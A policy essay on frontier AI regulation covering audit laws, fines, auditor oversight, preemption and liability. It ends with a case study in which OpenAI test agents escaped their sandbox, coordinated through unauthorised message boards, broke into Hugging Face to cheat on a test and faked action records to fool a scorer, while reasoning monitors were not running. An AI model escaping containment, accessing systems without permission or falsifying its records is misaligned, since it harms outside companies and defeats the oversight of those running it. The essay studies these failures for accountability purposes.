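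New York has the best chance of fixing this without a new law. Its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that fees on developers fund the office that will do the work. The department could start by naming a few tests that every framework must include.

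The EU AI Act itself requires companies to reduce risks, so the duty applies whatever their own policies say. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Companies can follow the Code of Practice or show in some other way that they comply.

The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Few people are qualified, so companies may use the second exception often. The EU gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

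### How Illinois brought the audit back

American legislators had tried to require audits before. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included yearly independent audits and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, or 30% for repeat violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts that bill with SB 53, the narrower law that followed. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the audit industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law doesn't require audits. Legislators also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

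New York's March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois then passed an audit duty by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These votes suggest that audits were less politically difficult than the history in California implied.

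The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gets several things right. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The report must describe the methods, the company's internal controls and any material deviation from the law. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

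But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Nobody licenses auditors or repeats a sample of their work. It is unclear whether the ban on financial interests covers free computing from a developer, which some evaluators rely on. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, which would make a careful report harder to write.

The law doesn't clearly give Illinois a fuller report than the public gets. The company must send the state a redacted copy, and the clause on further access also includes the words "with redactions". A later clause keeps any unredacted copy in the state's possession out of public records, so the legislature may have expected officials to see one. Illinois should clarify this before the first audits, because a regulator that sees only what the company leaves in can't judge whether the redactions are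 fair.

The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means whether it followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The company doesn't have to fix what the auditor finds, although the state could use a report of a broken commitment as evidence in a penalty case. Heron's unreviewed changes in February 2027 would come nearly a year before these audit rules apply.

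### What the maximum fine costs

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025, its latest full year, was about $13 billion, or about $1 million every 40 minutes.

| Rule | Penalty | Share of $13 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
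| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| New York's original bill, repeat violation | $30 million | 0.2% | 20 hours |
| Draft Great American AI Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 0.2% | 20 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue | $390 million | 3% | 11 days |

The EU can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. The draft Great American AI Act has the same cap but counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a year's delay in hiring an auditor could cost a company up to $365 million.

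Deterrence depends on how the expected fine compares with what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model two weeks early without a required test, and has an even chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $40 million for the gamble to lose money on average. In California, skipping the test and then making a false statement about it might count as two violations. The maximum fine would then be $2 million, and the expected fine $1 million.

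Companies do have other reasons to obey. A court's finding that a developer lied about safety could drive away customers or lead shareholders to sue, and employees may not want to work there. But these consequences depend on publicity, so they do little to deter a breach that nobody hears of. Cruise's history suggests that losing permission to operate hurts a company much more than a fine. The EU's power to restrict a model probably matters more than its 3% fine.

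### Who could supervise the auditors

An audit law moves some trust from the developer to its auditor, so somebody has to check the auditor too. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would measure the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short.

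This would help a government that can't hire enough AI experts or revise its rules quickly. But a private regulator could attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, but a government that can measure results well enough to catch a lenient regulator already has much of the expertise it wanted private regulators to supply. Serious accidents are also too rare to measure results by, so officials would have to examine the regulators' methods.

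The June 2026 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives comes close to this plan. It would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The centre could order extra audits after an incident or to reproduce an earlier auditor's findings, like the backchecks in Gujarat. It would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected.

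These auditors would also judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois doesn't require. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a strange test for public safety. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits could pass despite a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $200 billion. The people who suffered the damage also might not be the ones who received the benefits.

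The draft is weaker on independence and public disclosure. The developer would still choose its own auditor. The reports would go to the centre and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the audit section does not require anyone to publish them. If an auditor decided that a company's breach posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have up to seven days to refer the matter to prosecutors, which seems far too long.

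Licensed auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had checked, unless the victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would audit models if an honest mistake could lead to a claim for billions of dollars. But the draft also protects auditors who are grossly careless, leaving the loss of a licence as the main punishment.

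A French breast-implant scandal shows why that matters. The manufacturer, PIP, secretly used industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections. TÜV Rheinland, a German company that PIP paid, kept certifying PIP's quality system. Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found it negligent, which wouldn't have been enough under the House draft's standard.

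Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that by September leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business.

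FINRA's strength comes from the law behind it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. If an AI standards body lacked similar legal backing, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The industry could supply much of the body's technical knowledge, but it shouldn't have a majority of the votes.

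Votes on standards can be worth a lot of money. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won the vote. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel conduit makers in 1988, but plastic conduit had stayed out of that edition of the code.

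Accounting offers the best model for supervising auditors. American accountants largely policed themselves until Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other services, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. In 2002 Congress passed a law creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), under the SEC's supervision. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can punish firms. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. The law also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

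PCAOB inspectors review the evidence behind some of a firm's audits. In 2023 they found that about 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. They deliberately choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The rate is still worryingly high for a profession with a century of experience, and a new AI audit industry would probably do worse at first.

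The PCAOB has itself had trouble with capture. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight board would therefore need a waiting period before its staff could join an audit firm, and it should wait as long as possible to choose which audits to inspect.

The most promising design is a public board that licenses auditors, as in the House draft, and inspects their work, as the PCAOB does. The board should also assign an auditor to each developer, because the PCAOB's inspections haven't solved the problem of companies choosing their own auditors.

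### Is it too early for standards?

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for frontier safety audits. Latham & Watkins also expects auditors to be hard to find, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but in America that phrase normally refers to standards for auditing financial accounts.

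Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is also wary of early standards. The case for waiting is that the science is immature and a legal standard is hard to change. If a law required today's tests, companies would build compliance departments around them, auditors would learn to run them, and everyone would have a reason to keep the tests after they stopped being useful. In 2025, Ball proposed a voluntary system in which developers could seek certification from private bodies supervised by the government. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

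This is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark into a statute. Like Cotra's objection, it is much weaker against audits of conduct, which need no new science. Legislators can put the duty in law and let a regulator revise the technical standards every year, with standards expiring if nobody renews them.

Audits can also begin before standards are settled, as they did in accounting. From 1933, companies selling securities to the American public were legally required to have their accounts independently audited, but the profession didn't adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have fraudulently reported about $19 million of assets that didn't exist. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't include inspecting inventory in person. Auditors began doing so after the fraud.

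In this example, the early audits gave investors false comfort for years, which is what critics of AI audits fear. But the profession learned from the failure which check was missing. With AI, one missed danger might be catastrophic, so auditors should state the limits of their early reports plainly, and those reports shouldn't count as permission to release a model.

### What it costs smaller companies

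Large companies can use regulation to keep out competitors because they have more lawyers and more influence over the rules. Illinois reduces this risk by exempting start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from its audit. For a company just above that limit, a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of revenue, plus the cost of preparing the records.

The revenue limit may exempt too many companies. Until the March amendments, New York defined large developers by computing power. Under the new definition, a start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained a very dangerous model could avoid most of the duties because it had sold nothing yet. California requires its technology department to reconsider the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department should recommend covering any developer that exceeds a limit on either revenue or spending on computing power.

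A shortage of auditors may hurt smaller companies more. If six large companies hire all the qualified auditors, the next company that needs an audit could wait months. A regulator could reserve some auditing capacity for smaller developers, or extend a deadline when a company can prove that it looked for an auditor in time.

### Congress and the states

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on theirs, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

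Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to speed up his bill to create an AI Safety Board by using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He planned to ask the Senate to pass a requirement for safety testing before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). A Republican objected on 29 September, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). That single objection doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

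A separate group of senators was negotiating a broader bill. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill was the most likely way for Congress to act in 2026, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by the end of September.

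OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, writes that it would require developers to embed outside evaluators, which would make a voluntary arrangement like METR's at Anthropic mandatory. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The dispute over state laws is partly about cost. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states use nearly the same definitions and core duties, and have together effectively set a national standard. The latter description seems closer to the truth for frontier developers. Although the laws differ, a company that prepares for the strictest state will meet most of the other two states' requirements.

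President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order he signed in December 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of losing money may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

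The draft Great American AI Act would go much further, stopping states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including decisions before deployment about whether a model meets safety thresholds. It would leave general laws and rules about deployed products in place. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

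The timing is a serious flaw. The ban on state laws would take effect immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, so these duties might not apply under either state or federal law during that time. The federal duties would also expire after three years, so each developer might undergo only four or five audits before Congress had to renew the law.

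There are good reasons for a federal law. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and federal agencies have classified information that Illinois will never see. States can also do little about military use. California, for example, has accepted that its law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Congress could set a minimum and still let states go further.

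If companies need a single set of rules, Illinois has a sensible compromise. It lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard is equivalent and requires audits at least as strict. Congress could apply the same condition by cancelling a state duty only when a federal duty of equal strength takes effect.

### The antitrust suit

Industry agreements have a legal limit that laws don't, because competitors can be sued over them. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

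Executives can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement, so the suit looks weak if it rests on speeches alone. It would be much stronger with evidence that the executives had privately agreed when to release models or how many to train. A good motive might not protect them from liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

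Companies can probably share a testing method or warn one another about a security flaw without much risk. A joint decision to delay products is riskier, because customers lose something they would otherwise have had. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk suggested rival developers test one another's models before release. The risk of that arrangement is between the other two, because competitors would learn a lot about each other's plans and could hold up a product for commercial reasons.

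Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. A waiver might help if it covered named subjects, expired after a year or two and required the companies to publish minutes. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that is legally required to delay a release doesn't need its competitors' agreement.

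### What liability suits add

The fines in the three state laws go to the state, and Illinois's statute expressly creates no right for individuals to sue under it. Someone harmed by a model has to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence or product liability. A victim who wins can collect damages, which can be far higher than $1 million.

Lawsuits can also bring out information that companies wouldn't publish. In Musk's suit against Altman, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice asked for a delay. But many cases end before trial, and a settlement can compensate a family without the public learning what the company knew. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle suits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides.

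A lawsuit also needs a victim and proof of what caused the harm, so it is a poor way to deal with a skipped test that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The developer might not have enough money to pay for a large enough catastrophe. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance, and they also have to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than the insurance covers. Legislators could require something similar of frontier developers, whose insurers would then have a reason to demand good audits.

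## Following one case from warning to consequence: OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

Lawsuits and insurance matter once somebody has suffered a loss. In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI had at least four chances to act before the loss, so it is a good test of the other remedies.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, trying to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised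 change in any software it shipped.

### Who knew what, and when

Two OpenAI employees gave the first warning months before the attack. According to a New York Times report of 29 September, they emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security precautions. The report draws on messages that the newspaper's reporters saw, and Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

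The Times wrote that the executives ignored the two employees, but "overruled" would be more accurate, since the executives answered and gave a reason. The published passage doesn't show that the employees predicted an attack on another company, but they were right about the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, weren't running on the tests that led to the attack.

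Most of the later dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The account of Hugging Face's report to law enforcement comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn that monitoring during tests is inadequate | Executives put the release schedule first |
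| 12 May | Agents begin leaving one another messages during training | Probably nobody at OpenAI yet |
| Late May | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and some use strangers' exposed Hugging Face accounts | An internal team sees messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
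| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | Security staff take the service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | OpenAI's account of the restart names no one |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement | Hugging Face doesn't know who did it |
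| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI doesn't know that its agents did it |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

One team at OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded more broadly that OpenAI "knew." The responders on 27 June also learned that agents were using an internal service to pass messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident weren't aware of the messages or what they meant. They treated the incident as a security fault and closed the holes they had found. They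 restarted the tests within two days, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything. People in the company had the information, but they weren't the ones making the decision.

OpenAI's first public account also made its detection sound better than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the August report, the 19 July alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the separate attack on Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intruders and announced the attack. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI staff didn't realise that the models had broken out a second time until that announcement. Once OpenAI understood, it moved quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next.

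### Who decided, and under whose rules

People at very different levels made these decisions. Top executives decided against more monitoring, on-call staff let the June test continue, and an unnamed person restarted the tests in July. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing, containing and restarting activity after a model misbehaves, which suggests those rights weren't clear before.

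OpenAI set the rules itself. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' models have so that it could measure the most its models could do, which it needs to know before deciding how to protect a release. This is reasonable as long as the models are monitored in some other way. OpenAI had the tools for that, since it was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests.

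Probably no law required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May or June. Nobody was hurt, and California's law covers a near miss only if the model dangerously deceives its developer. METR and Redwood found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions to fool an automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful fakes, all small. A lawyer could argue about whether fooling a scorer amounts to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would first have had to notice the falsified records.

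### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. Previously unknown software flaws also contributed. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened.

It is hard to accept that all of this was "rare". Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 September that another group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported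 that agents had been probing Hugging Face's site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's August report had described agents using exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but said there was no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of its staff's decisions on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post for the public that they "should have". Only "should have" clearly admits fault. A regulator ought to ask first why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, which neither document explains.

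OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", but a week later it called it an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. If the later description is correct, most rules that take effect at release wouldn't have applied to the model. But an unreleased model can still matter to later releases. Agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as the later Astra, took part in the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

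### What METR and Redwood could examine

Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by 24 July other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details than the first statement had given. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate.

Three people expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, working with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the limits of this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, about 1,300 transcripts in all. They revised their report substantially each time and spent six days there in total. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the transcripts, since nobody could have forced it to.

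The investigators couldn't query the main model. OpenAI had cut off access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure rather than retrieve it themselves. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. There was far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed errors but no lies in Sol's work, and admitted that it might not have caught a lie.

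The agreed scope limited the review more than the access did. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the late-May sighting. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test, and none about what staff knew or decided. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims.

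The best outside investigation of the case contains a great deal about what the agents did but almost nothing about who let the tests continue. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account and the employees who spoke to reporters for that information.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public. It limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR wrote that the text notes any other important omissions. It also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this concern affected some of its judgement calls when drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to worry about being invited back.

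### What happened to OpenAI

OpenAI imposed the largest consequences so far on itself. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Three days later Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The August pauses in training followed, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays. In late September it announced a further pause on its most capable models, though this may have been a continuation of the earlier one.

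These pauses were expensive, but OpenAI decided when they began and what would end them. It released Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its report on the attack. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet OpenAI's safety bar, so that decision is at most an indirect consequence of the attack.

Florida wanted a court to decide instead. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and sold it without proper safeguards. On 28 September he asked a state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) places the filing in Highlands County. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT.

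The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

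Florida's request is bold, but its legal basis looks like a poor fit. The suit relies on consumer protection law and concerns a product that people in Florida use, but a model that no consumer ever used carried out most of the attack. A judge might well accept that OpenAI's testing was careless and still doubt that this lawsuit is the right way to address it. California's November suit is more relevant because it concerns the attack itself and seeks penalties.

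No federal sanction for the attack appears to have followed either. Walker and Lotz describe the federal government as "declining to enact guardrails". A criminal case seems unlikely, because American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

A month earlier, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw two models, though the department didn't publicly identify a specific threat. It took no comparable public step when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. There may be a good explanation, such as OpenAI having already shut the model down, but officials acting under unwritten rules don't have to give one.

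### What each remedy would have caught

No one can test how the summer of 2026 would have gone under different rules, so the assessments of each remedy below are inferences, some more certain than others.

**Employee protection.** A stronger whistleblower law would probably have made little difference on its own. The two employees did speak up, and to people with the power to act, but they needed someone who could overrule an executive. If OpenAI's safety committee had received the same emails, it could have insisted on monitoring before the tests continued. No other remedy could have worked much earlier. But the committee would have had to delay a release because of a worry, before any incident had occurred.

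**Embedded assessors.** Charnock and colleagues want assessors to check whether a company's monitors cover all important agent activity. In April, a list of unmonitored workloads would have been enough to reveal the gap. This is one of the safer inferences, but it assumes the assessors could examine test environments as well as everyday coding agents. Embedded assessors would also have helped after the incident. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI eight days after the public announcement, whereas a team with standing access could have started on 20 July and perhaps questioned the model before OpenAI restricted access to it.

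Current state rules on incident reporting would probably not have produced a report before the attack. If companies had to report any unauthorised use of an outsider's accounts, Hugging Face could have had a warning around the end of May, six weeks before the attack. That assumes the team that saw the internet access also saw whose accounts the agents were using, which OpenAI hasn't established publicly. A simple internal log might have helped nearly as much, because the responders on 27 June could have looked up what happened in May. METR proposed in July that companies record such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reported.

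Under OpenAI's new alarm rule, staff must respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 27 June alert was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI instead claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also isn't enough by itself, since the staff on duty in June received one and let the test continue.

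OpenAI could have required its safety committee's approval to restart the tests after 5 July. The committee would have caught the problem only if someone had told it about the earlier sightings. Otherwise it would have seen a repaired security fault and very likely agreed to the restart. OpenAI says the committee oversaw the review after the attack, but that doesn't show what the committee knew beforehand.

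A yearly audit could have caught the June alert only if it happened to take place at the right time. An audit at any time could have found that monitoring was missing, but only if it checked against a standard that required monitoring during tests. An audit after the incident would be much more useful, because it could establish who approved the restart and what they had read.

**Government review and penalties.** The White House's early-access scheme is for models on their way to release, so it would not have covered the internal model. The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover it either. Those rules may be more likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and is publicly available, but the EU couldn't yet enforce them in July. Although a fine wouldn't have detected anything, the threat of one might have changed the executives' answer to the two employees if a law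 had required monitoring and the likely penalty had been larger than the cost of a late release.

Most of the uncertainty is about a few decisions, and OpenAI presumably still has records of them. An investigator with a subpoena should ask for the executives' reply to the two employees, the notes of the team that saw the agents online in late May, the on-call log for 27 June, and whatever approval allowed the tests to restart on 7 July.
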